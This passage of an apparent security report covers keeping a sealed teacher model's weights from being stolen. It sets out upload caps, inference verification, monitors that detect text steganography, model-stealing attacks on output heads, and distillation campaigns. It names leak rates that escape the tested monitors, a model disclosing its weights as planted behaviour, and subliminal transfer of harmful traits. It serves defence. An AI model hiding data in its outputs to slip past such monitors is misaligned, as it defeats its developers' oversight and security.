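Reliability is a bigger difficulty, because the two copies of the model must compute exactly the same probabilities, and tiny numerical differences between machines can garble everything that follows. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code at regular intervals, but they consider the problem unsolved. Operators of a sealed teacher have an easier task than those of a public service, because they can use identical hardware on both sides, decompress a test copy before sending a batch, and resend any part that fails.

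#### Shorter answers and yes/no questions

Rinberg and colleagues also tried methods that don't preserve the original text. In one, they asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to work out the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length, and compressing them gave a ratio of 0.03 to 0.04. This method might suit short factual explanations, but it removes steps a student may need to see. They checked only whether the answers stayed correct, and did not train a student on the shortened text.

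Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions. The transfer is therefore 0.0006 to 0.004 times the size of a full answer from Opus.

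The researchers tested the method on problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger Claude model had got right. With ten bits of help, Haiku fixed 23 to 72 percent of them on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. But it did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the gain came from checking its work. Haiku fixed 19 percent of the grade-school math problems alone and 23 percent with Opus's help, while for programming problems the figures were 36 and 38 percent.

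Opus also had the correct answer when it replied. A teacher solving new problems often wouldn't have the answer, and a developer with the answer could check the student's work automatically without a teacher. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production because it succeeds on only some problems.

Ten-bit corrections for a million problems would total 1.25 MB, but they couldn't replace a million worked solutions. A student that lacks a necessary technique is unlikely to generate a question about it. The result is more relevant to grading, where the student has already written several attempts and the teacher only has to pick the best one, which takes 3 bits if there are eight.

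### How much time the cap buys

Weights can be compressed too, perhaps 16-fold or more with little loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to copy them at 5.5 GB a day from a year to about three weeks. To make copying take a year again, the operators would have to lower the cap to about 340 MB a day. Exporting the compressed solutions would then take five days, which is still practical, but exporting the compressed 500 billion tokens would take almost nine months, so bulk text would again be a borderline case.

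A thief probably couldn't use the whole cap, though. If stolen data took up all the capacity, the developer's own outputs would stop arriving and someone would investigate, so the thief would have to send less or hide the weights in permitted traffic. Greenblatt suggests making a slow theft harder by regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the model's behavior. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle wouldn't fit together until the thief worked out how to realign them.

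Rinberg describes the cap mainly as a way to give people time to detect and stop a theft. The worst case is a theft that ends before anyone can react, for example when an attacker takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap just high enough for this traffic would delay a thief by one day, or by about ten days with the best lossless compression.

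One objection is that this estimate is too pessimistic, because a large company spreads its traffic across several sites. If ten data centers each handled a tenth of the traffic, each could have a tenth of the cap, and a thief in any one of them would need ten times as long to steal the weights. A commenter on Rinberg's post replied that Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, which would mean about 7 TB of output a day if a tenth of the tokens were output. Split across ten sites, that would be 700 GB each, but the commenter estimated that traffic had since grown about 16-fold and concluded that each site might send out 1 to 10 TB a day, about the size of a frontier model's weights. Growth in traffic may therefore have canceled the benefit of dividing it.

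Dividing the traffic between sites also fails against an attacker who has broken into several of them, because each site holds a full copy of the weights and the attacker could leak a different part from each. A sealed teacher's work fits in one building, so there is little reason to divide its traffic.

A single enclave can also have a tighter cap than a public service. A public service needs spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief could use that capacity at quiet times. A teacher working in batches has no busy hours, so the operators can set the cap close to what the current job needs and reduce it almost to zero when the job ends.

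Other work in the enclave makes it harder to stay under the cap. The 10,000 research agents considered earlier would write about 86 GB of text a day, nearly 16 times the cap. Most of it could stay inside, but if about 6 percent had to leave, it would fill the cap and leave no room for teaching data. The agents' messages could easily use more of the cap than the million worked solutions, which need less than four days' worth of it in a year.

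## Could stolen weights be hidden in the training data, and would checks catch it?

An intruder who controls the teacher's servers could hide pieces of the weights in the text the teacher writes, but checks can make this far too slow to steal all the weights. In the worked example, a leak slow enough to escape current checks would carry about 0.1 percent of the weights in 500 billion tokens, though it could still carry an encryption key.

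An upload limit doesn't stop this kind of theft, because the hidden data takes up no extra room. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so tampered software could steer which words the teacher produces, encoding a message for someone who knows the code while the text still looks normal. Hiding information in ordinary-looking material is called steganography.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from information theory to limit how much data the text could hide. Text that follows the teacher's probabilities can't hide more data than its own size after the best possible compression. The 500 billion tokens compress to about 90 GB, so they could hide at most 4.5 percent of the 2 TB weight file. But if the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold, the text could hold more than two-thirds of them.

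The thief also needs a copy of the text. An accomplice can get the text from a public model as a customer. A sealed teacher's text goes to the developer's own training systems, so an accomplice would have to work for the developer, break into those systems, or wait for the developer to publish the dataset.

### How inference verification works

Inference verification means rerunning the model on trusted machines to check that its recorded outputs are what it should have produced. This is possible because the computer picks each token using a random-looking number that it calculates from a starting value, called a seed.

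In the earlier tea example, the teacher gave "cup" a probability of 0.60, "mug" 0.35 and "lake" 0.05. One way to choose the next word is to divide the range from 0 to 1 so that "cup" covers 0 to 0.60, "mug" 0.60 to 0.95, and "lake" the rest. If the seed produces 0.72, the next word is "mug". Anyone with the same model, preceding text and seed should get the same word.

The full procedure has seven steps:

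1. A trusted system generates a random seed for each request and commits to it, so that an intruder can't pick a convenient one.
2. The teacher writes its text on the ordinary servers, using that seed.
3. A tamper-evident log records the input, the output, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
4. A trusted system picks outputs to check, at random and in secret.
5. A verification server reads each chosen input and output. At every position, it works out which token the seed should have produced after the text so far.
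6. Software compares the expected tokens with the actual ones and scores each mismatch by how easily a harmless numerical difference could explain it.
7. If the mismatches look suspicious, the operators block the output or investigate the machine that wrote it.

The rerun takes much less compute than writing the text because the verification server only scores existing text. Checking all 500 billion tokens in the worked example would take about 64 accelerators for 90 days, compared with 500 accelerators to write them. The server needs its own copy of the weights, but it only has to report whether each output passed, so its operators can restrict its outgoing data very tightly.

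Step 6 needs an allowance because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. That order can change with the type of chip, the software, and the number of texts the chip is processing together. Suppose the verification server calculates 0.601 for "cup", while the teacher's servers calculated 0.600. If the seed's number is 0.72, both still get "mug". If it is 0.6005, the teacher's servers get "mug" and the verification server gets "cup". A mismatch this close to the boundary is probably harmless. But rounding can't explain why the teacher wrote "lake" if the seed's number was 0.30.

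Harmless mismatches are uncommon. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, chips and software setups and found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible.

### How much could still get through

Rinberg and colleagues didn't try to guess how an intruder would hide data. They counted how many different tokens the check would accept at each position:

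most that can leak at one position = log₂(number of accepted tokens)

If the check accepts only one token at a position, the intruder has no choice of token and can't send any information there. Two acceptable tokens allow 1 bit, and eight allow 3 bits. Adding up the bits across all positions gives an upper bound on the leak, whatever method the intruder uses.

The tests covered four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 chatbot prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound on hidden data was less than 0.5 percent of what the output could carry if an intruder could choose every token freely. The checks would therefore slow a theft more than 200-fold. The worked example's 500 billion tokens take up 1 TB, so the bound is about 5 GB, or a quarter of a percent of the weights.

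The paper gives two different false-positive rates (the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags). The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. The results appear in graphs, and no table shows which figure is correct. Over 500 billion tokens, a 1 percent rate would produce 5 billion false flags, compared with 50 million at 0.01 percent.

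The bound assumes that the log is complete, the verification server is honest, and the intruder can't predict which outputs the server will check. It holds even if the intruder knows the seed. If the intruder doesn't know the seed, Rinberg and colleagues estimate a limit of slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, though they call the model behind that estimate very simplified.

### Combining evidence from many responses

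A patient intruder might leave too little evidence in any one response to justify an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine evidence across responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) introduces a monitor that combines it while keeping false alarms rare.

The monitor first measures how often harmless responses contain mismatches, at seven levels of severity. The further a mismatch is from a near-tie, the more severe it is. It then keeps a running score for each level, starting at 1, and multiplies it after every response by

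1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch at least that severe, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless responses contain such a mismatch. The monitor sets λ, which is how strongly it reacts, using only earlier responses.

Suppose q is 0.10 and λ is 5. A response with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If 10 percent of harmless responses contain one, the average factor is 0.10 × 5.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 1, so harmless traffic does not raise the score on average. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. The chance that harmless traffic will set it off is at most 1 percent, no matter how long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and equipment stay the same as in the initial measurements.

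Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 streams for each setting, each with 250 responses resampled from a pool of 250 real ones. They simulated intruders with and without the seed. An intruder with the seed knows which token the verification server expects and can make its changes look more like harmless mismatches.

| Model | Median responses before the alarm, intruder without the seed | Share of streams caught, intruder with the seed, by hidden bits per token |
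|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007; 46% at 0.018; 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010; 100% at 0.026; 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010; 0% at 0.024; 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007; 0% at 0.017; 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor caught every stream from an intruder who didn't have the seed, and it raised no false alarms. So it is very valuable to keep the seed off the servers that run the model, for example by having a separate, isolated machine choose the tokens. However, the researchers don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an intruder took over a server completely.

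The monitor did worst on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models had three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two, which makes a leak harder to detect. The teacher in the worked example has the same kind of design. The researchers point out that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

They also tested the earlier rule, which labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, with an alarm set to sound at the first dangerous token. This raised false alarms on 98 to 100 percent of harmless streams and caught none of the intruders who lacked the seed, because their mismatches counted only as suspicious. This result is partly due to sounding the alarm at a single token, which Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 98 percent rate would be expected if only about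 4 of the 250 harmless responses contained a dangerous token. That is roughly 0.01 percent of tokens, so the lower of the two published false-positive rates looks more plausible, at least for this model. The missed intruders also suggest that the 0.5 percent leak bound is reliable only if operators act when suspicious tokens become unusually common.

### A slow leak in the worked example

The monitor never caught the intruder who hid 0.03 bits per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B's output. At that rate, the worked example's 500 billion tokens would carry

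0.03 × 500 billion ÷ 8 = about 1.9 GB

That is 0.1 percent of the 2 TB weight file. The thief would need more than a thousand such datasets for the whole file, or about 67 if the weights were first compressed 16-fold. A million worked solutions totaling 10 billion tokens would carry only 38 MB. At OLMoE's rate of 0.046 bits per token, at which the monitor nearly always missed the hidden data, the 500 billion tokens would carry 2.9 GB.

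These figures extrapolate a long way from tests of 250 responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses came to about 70,000 tokens, one seven-millionth of the teacher's output. A longer run could help the defender because evidence accumulates, but only if the leak causes more mismatches than q allows. q is high because it was set using only 125 responses. Even for a type of mismatch that never appeared in them, the researchers' formula would give a q of 5.6 percent. With 100,000 responses, that q would fall below 0.01 percent, and the monitor could detect much slower leaks. But a real intruder might use better methods than the simulated ones, and a much larger teacher might produce more harmless mismatches.

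A secret as small as an encryption key would still get through. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits in about 8,500 tokens, which is shorter than one 10,000-token worked solution. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, would need only the key. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting backups with keys that the teacher's servers never receive.

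### Why a teacher's work is easier to check

Checks on a teacher's outputs can prevent a leak as well as detect it, because a batch can stay inside the enclave until the checks are finished, whereas a public service usually has to check its outputs after sending them. If a worked solution fails, the operators can discard it or have the teacher rewrite it without any customer noticing.

The provider of a public model would probably check only a random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, 460 random checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. This works against bulk theft, but it would probably miss a key hidden in a single message. The developer of a sealed teacher can check every output. It also keeps the outputs as training data, so it can check them again when better methods appear, though by then it may be too late to stop the leak.

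#### Removing the numerical noise

The developer may also be able to eliminate the harmless differences, which would leave even an intruder with the seed nowhere to hide data. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, if the operators recorded the following:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
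- how the model was split across chips
- the software versions
- how many texts the chips were processing together (the batch size)

The check then becomes pass or fail. The exceptions were a few models, including the large Chinese model Kimi-K2-Thinking, that stored their weights as low-precision whole numbers and used software that added results in whatever order they arrived.

On a public service, the batch size changes constantly as requests come and go. One remedy is software that gives the same result for any batch size, but it can be slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version, from Thinking Machines, cut output by about 61.5 percent and that a later version reduced the loss to about 34 percent. Cankaya puts the loss for Thinking Machines' version at about 20 percent and notes that DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own software. *LLM-42*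 (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's total output by 56 percent, and suggests that this may be why the technique is rare outside debugging and verification.

A teacher's operators can avoid most of this slowdown by planning the batches in advance. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable results mainly through scheduling and padding (filling unused places in a batch so that its shape stays the same). *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixed the shape of each batch and got identical outputs even when the other texts in the batch changed, with processing only 0.5 to 0.8 percent slower than for an ordinary batch. Its tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters on one or two chips, so the method still needs testing on a teacher spread across 64.

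An exact check needs more hardware than an approximate one because it has to generate the text again, one token at a time. Scoring the finished text all at once involves slightly different rounding, so the results don't match exactly. For the 500 billion tokens, the exact check would take another 500 accelerators, compared with 64 for the approximate check. A developer could run the approximate check on everything and the exact check on a random sample and the most suspicious outputs.

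If the verification server uses the same type of chip as the teacher, a back door in that chip could affect both. Cankaya wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of four NVIDIA chips. The software's results matched the chips' for the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Such software is slow, but it could check a small sample without relying on accelerators.

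The checks have to cover every choice the servers make. If the teacher writes four solutions and the servers keep one, the choice could carry 2 bits of hidden data. Over a million problems, that is 250 KB, which is tiny compared with the weights but enough for thousands of keys. The log therefore has to include the rejected solutions, and the verification server has to repeat the grading that selected the one kept. Restarts also have to be counted, because an intruder could otherwise keep restarting until a random seed gave the output they wanted.

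### Checking soft targets

Both detection studies tested only text. The probabilities in soft targets are harder to check because their last digits can vary harmlessly from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on four models and several types of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less.

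This is a serious gap because soft targets contain so many numbers. Suppose the check had to ignore one bit of each number. With 64 entries per token, the soft targets for 20 trillion tokens could then hold 160 TB of hidden data, or 80 times the size of the weights. For on-policy distillation with one score per token, the scores for the 82 billion tokens considered earlier could hold about 10 GB, or 0.5 percent of the weights.

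Rounding would remove most of the noise. If one machine calculates 0.3512 and another 0.3509, both round to 0.35. But some values would still differ, since 0.3551 rounds to 0.36 and 0.3549 to 0.35. If the harmless variation is up to 0.0005 in either direction and the developer rounds to the nearest 0.01, about a tenth of values are close enough to a boundary to round up or down. The check would have to accept both results for those values, and an intruder could choose between them to hide data. In the example with 64 entries, the hidden capacity would fall from 160 TB to 16 TB, still eight times the size of the weights. The true figure would be lower, since most of the 64 probabilities are close to zero and vary little. But rounding to 0.01 would also turn many of them into zero, so the student would learn less from them.

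Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, faced the same boundary problem when they tried to reproduce a training run on different chips. They recorded which way the first machine rounded so that the second could copy it. That wouldn't stop a leak, because the verification server would be copying the intruder's choices. A sealed teacher's developer could instead export the verification server's rounded values, so that nothing calculated on the teacher's own servers would leave. This would require scoring all the text twice.

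Exact reproduction is a better solution, and soft targets are well suited to it. The text is fixed, the operators can plan the batches, and the original job already consists of scoring, so an exact rerun takes no more compute than the first run. Cankaya's tests reproduced the probabilities themselves to the last bit. When the model scored texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, even changing the batch size made no difference.

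If the teacher's outputs can be reproduced exactly, rechecking a small random sample would probably catch a bulk theft. The soft targets for 20 trillion tokens take up 5.1 PB, so hiding 2 TB of weights would mean altering at least 0.04 percent of the pages. Rechecking about 12,000 random pages out of 20 billion would give a 99 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the same check would need about 190,000 pages, still a tiny fraction of the total.

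Matching probabilities show only that the model produces those numbers for that text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an intruder could write any text, run the real model on it, and produce numbers that pass. This isn't a problem for pretraining soft targets, because their text comes from outside the enclave. If the teacher wrote the text, however, the text needs its own check against the seed. And if the servers keep a random sample of the probabilities, as Google did for Gemma 3, a committed seed has to determine which entries they keep.

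### Leaks that a faithful rerun would repeat

Verification checks whether the servers ran the model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop a model from disclosing its weights when doing so is part of the model's normal behavior. If the teacher, run correctly, writes out information about its weights, the verification server will produce the same text and pass it. Someone could have planted this behavior during training, or the model could have developed it without anyone intending it.

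A teacher that only reads and writes text cannot directly read its weight file. An agent with software tools might be able to, so its tools must not have access to the machines that store the weights. Verification also misses data hidden in a student's weights, which leave the enclave separately if the student trains inside it.

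## What can be learned from the teacher's outputs and students without stealing its weights?

A thief who never gets the weight file can still learn some facts about the weights and copy many of the teacher's abilities. Nobody has found much use for the facts so far, but the abilities are valuable. In the worked example, a million step-by-step solutions would fit on a memory stick and could help a thief train a student about as good at those tasks as the developer's own.

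A thief who steals the exact weights has the teacher itself. A thief could instead learn facts about the weights, such as the width of a layer, which aren't enough to make a working model, or copy abilities into a different model that can do part of what the teacher does. An upload limit and inference verification guard against theft of the weights but can't prevent the other two, because the information is in outputs that the developer means to send out.

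### What probabilities reveal about the last layer

The leak comes from the output head, which turns the hidden state into one logit per token:

logits = W × h

Here d is the model's hidden width, h is the hidden state, which contains d numbers, and W is the output head, which has a row of d weights for each token. In a model shaped like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the output head computes about 128,000 logits from 7,168 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

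Suppose the hidden state were a single number. In the tea example, the teacher gave "cup" 0.60, "mug" 0.35 and "lake" 0.05. Taking natural logarithms and subtracting their average gives +1.01, +0.47 and −1.48. After some other text, the teacher might give the same words 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. The same calculation then gives +0.51, +0.23 and −0.74, about half the first set. Every text would produce some multiple of the same three numbers. An outsider who noticed this would know that the hidden width is one. They would also know the output head's three weights, apart from an unknown scale and a constant added to all three that doesn't affect the probabilities.

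For a real model, the procedure is similar:

1. Collect the full list of probabilities after more than d different texts.
2. Take logarithms, subtract each list's average and put the lists side by side in a large table.
3. Count how many of the lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. The count stops rising at d.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the independent directions in a table, to calculate W × G, where G is an unknown square table of d × d numbers.

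The outputs alone can't reveal the invertible matrix G, because a model with output head W × G and hidden state G⁻¹ × h produces the same logits as one with output head W and hidden state h. With a hidden width of 7,168, G contains about 51 million unknown numbers.

#### The attacks of 2024

Two research groups published this attack in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried it on six open models and found the hidden width to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

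Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of probabilities. OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token, until they had the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the output heads of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths.

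OpenAI asked for the GPT-3.5 figures not to be published, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) made their own estimate of the model's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. From nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities, they got a raw estimate of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the lists would raise the estimate.

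OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought removing the bias option would work, because nobody knew how to recover full lists without it.

#### Why soft targets bring the problem back

These defenses limit what customers can request, but a developer that stores soft targets keeps the teacher's probabilities on its own network. A file with the full probability lists for slightly more than 7,168 positions, or about eight pages of text, would be enough for the attack. The file would be under 2 GB, and an engineer might easily save one while debugging.

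Short lists of probabilities are much safer. Each new position adds a hidden state of 7,168 unknown numbers, but a list of 64 probabilities gives only 63 independent constraints on them. Almost any output head could fit such lists, so the calculation can't identify the real one.

Random sampling weakens this protection, because repeated samples after the same text contain different tokens. Many documents start with the same few words, and a thief could combine the lists of tokens sampled after those words. A thief who could send texts to the teacher could also have it score the same text repeatedly. Even so, the attack would need thousands of tokens after each of thousands of texts, and unlikely tokens rarely appear in a sample. The developer can make the attack harder by returning the same sample whenever a text is repeated and by leaving a bias option out of its scoring software.

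Even a successful attack would reveal little. The output head has less than 0.06 percent of the parameters in a model shaped like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the attacker would get it only in scrambled form. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper but finds the size of a bottleneck there, not the weights. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

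### Why a thief would want the training data

Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the critical assets that SL5 should protect, along with the models, the inputs, and the developer's research and software. They explain that an adversary could use outputs to distill or reverse engineer a model.

A finished training set is the most useful kind of output to steal, because the developer has already chosen the problems and removed the bad answers. The thief can download a good base model for free and train it cheaply. In the worked example, a million worked solutions contain 10 billion tokens. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on them once takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or about 830 accelerator-hours, which costs about $2,500 at $3 an hour. Training on the full 500 billion tokens would cost about $125,000.

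The thief can also use the data to train a larger student than the developer's, or several students. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how such data can be reused. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

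The training set would probably be more useful than anything customers can collect, because it contains the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI shows API customers only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, reports a test of how much this matters. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either the exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The comparison also included a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

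OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, and the test covered only one subject. The result still fits with the success of R1's students, which also learned from written reasoning. Showing only a summary of the reasoning doesn't fully protect it, because researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a summary. Students learned more from these reconstructions than from the answers and summaries alone.

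### What outsiders already get from public models

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The worked example's million solutions would contain a similar amount of text, already sorted and checked.

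The advisory describes several ways to get access, including through cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and premium subscriptions shared among teams. Some companies also test answer quality to detect countermeasures such as deliberately degraded output.

Some distillation campaigns try to extract a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes one that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

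Defenses have since improved. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. OpenAI also bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week. These measures would not stop someone from copying the training set from the developer's own network.

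#### How much distillation has helped Chinese developers

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

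The public evidence can't settle the dispute. It shows how much text the companies collected, but measuring the effect of that text would require training the same models without it. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the US government is tightening export controls and Chinese companies want credit for their own research. The experiments with student models give much better support to the smaller claim that distillation passes on useful skills.

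### How much of the teacher survives in a student

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss", while AsiaOne says it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Both can be true, depending on the student's size and the task. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper directly compares R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with its students. The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and three of these students solved.

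| Test | R1 | Student with 32 billion parameters | Student with 7 billion | Student with 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition math) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 28.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 16.9 |

The gap between student and teacher is small on the easiest test and large on the others, so an easy benchmark can make a student look almost as good as its teacher. The worked example's student has a tenth as many active parameters as its teacher, which would place it between the two smallest students in the table.

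Better training can narrow the gap between student and teacher. After on-policy distillation, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter student scored 74.4 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 85.7 percent for the larger of its two teachers. Xiaomi's student, which shared a starting point with its specialist teachers, nearly matched them.

Students also learn mainly what their training data covers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the data barely covered. These students are old and small by current standards, but the result is a reason not to judge a student by its style. Distillers deliberately use the fact that students learn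 what the data covers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that they can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often.

#### Stealing only the student

Someone who steals a deployed student's weights gets the developer's product and can remove its refusals, but gets the teacher's abilities only to the extent that the student learned them. Distilling the student through its public API usually gives even less, because the new model learns from the outputs of a student that already copies the teacher imperfectly.

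Once a student is on sale, the gap between the two models therefore protects the teacher's abilities, but it also limits what the developer can sell. A student that matched its teacher at everything would sell well, but it would expose nearly all the abilities that sealing was supposed to protect.

A student could also contain parts of the teacher's weights if the developer built it by pruning the teacher, that is, cutting pieces out of it and retraining what remains. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and then distilling from larger models. The developer of a sealed teacher should start its students from separate weights.

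### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

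Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned another teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

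The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student had started from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from a starting point that the student shares. The teacher's outputs then change by about J × Δ, where J is a table showing how much each output depends on each weight. If the student trains to match those outputs, its first step changes its weights by

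step = ε × Jᵀ × J × Δ

where ε is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is ε × |J × Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or not at all, whatever the text is about. Without a shared starting point, the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues also showed that an ability can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained a small image classifier to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match some of the classifier's unused outputs on random noise. The student recognized more than half of the digits in a test, though it had seen no digits during training.

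Later work suggests that the effect is fragile in language models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) looked for a similar transfer from a commercial teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. American models trained on its answers to financial problems got better at finance and showed no more censorship than before. Cloud and colleagues' results would predict this because the teacher and students had different starting points, so it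 doesn't show that distillation within one model family is safe.

A sealed teacher is unlikely to share a starting point with a much smaller student, but specialist teachers and their students often do. If such a teacher had a hidden harmful trait, it could pass the trait to a public product through data that looked harmless. A thief would benefit from a shared starting point only if they had a copy of the model the teacher started from, perhaps because that model was open or had been stolen earlier. The calculation covers only small changes and doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a teacher this way.

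### Compared with losing the weights

| What the thief gets | What it provides | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's weights | The teacher's full abilities, on any subject | The computing power to run it |
| The scrambled output head | The hidden width and a rough idea of the model's size | A working model |
| The training set | Examples for training any number of students | The teacher's abilities outside those examples |
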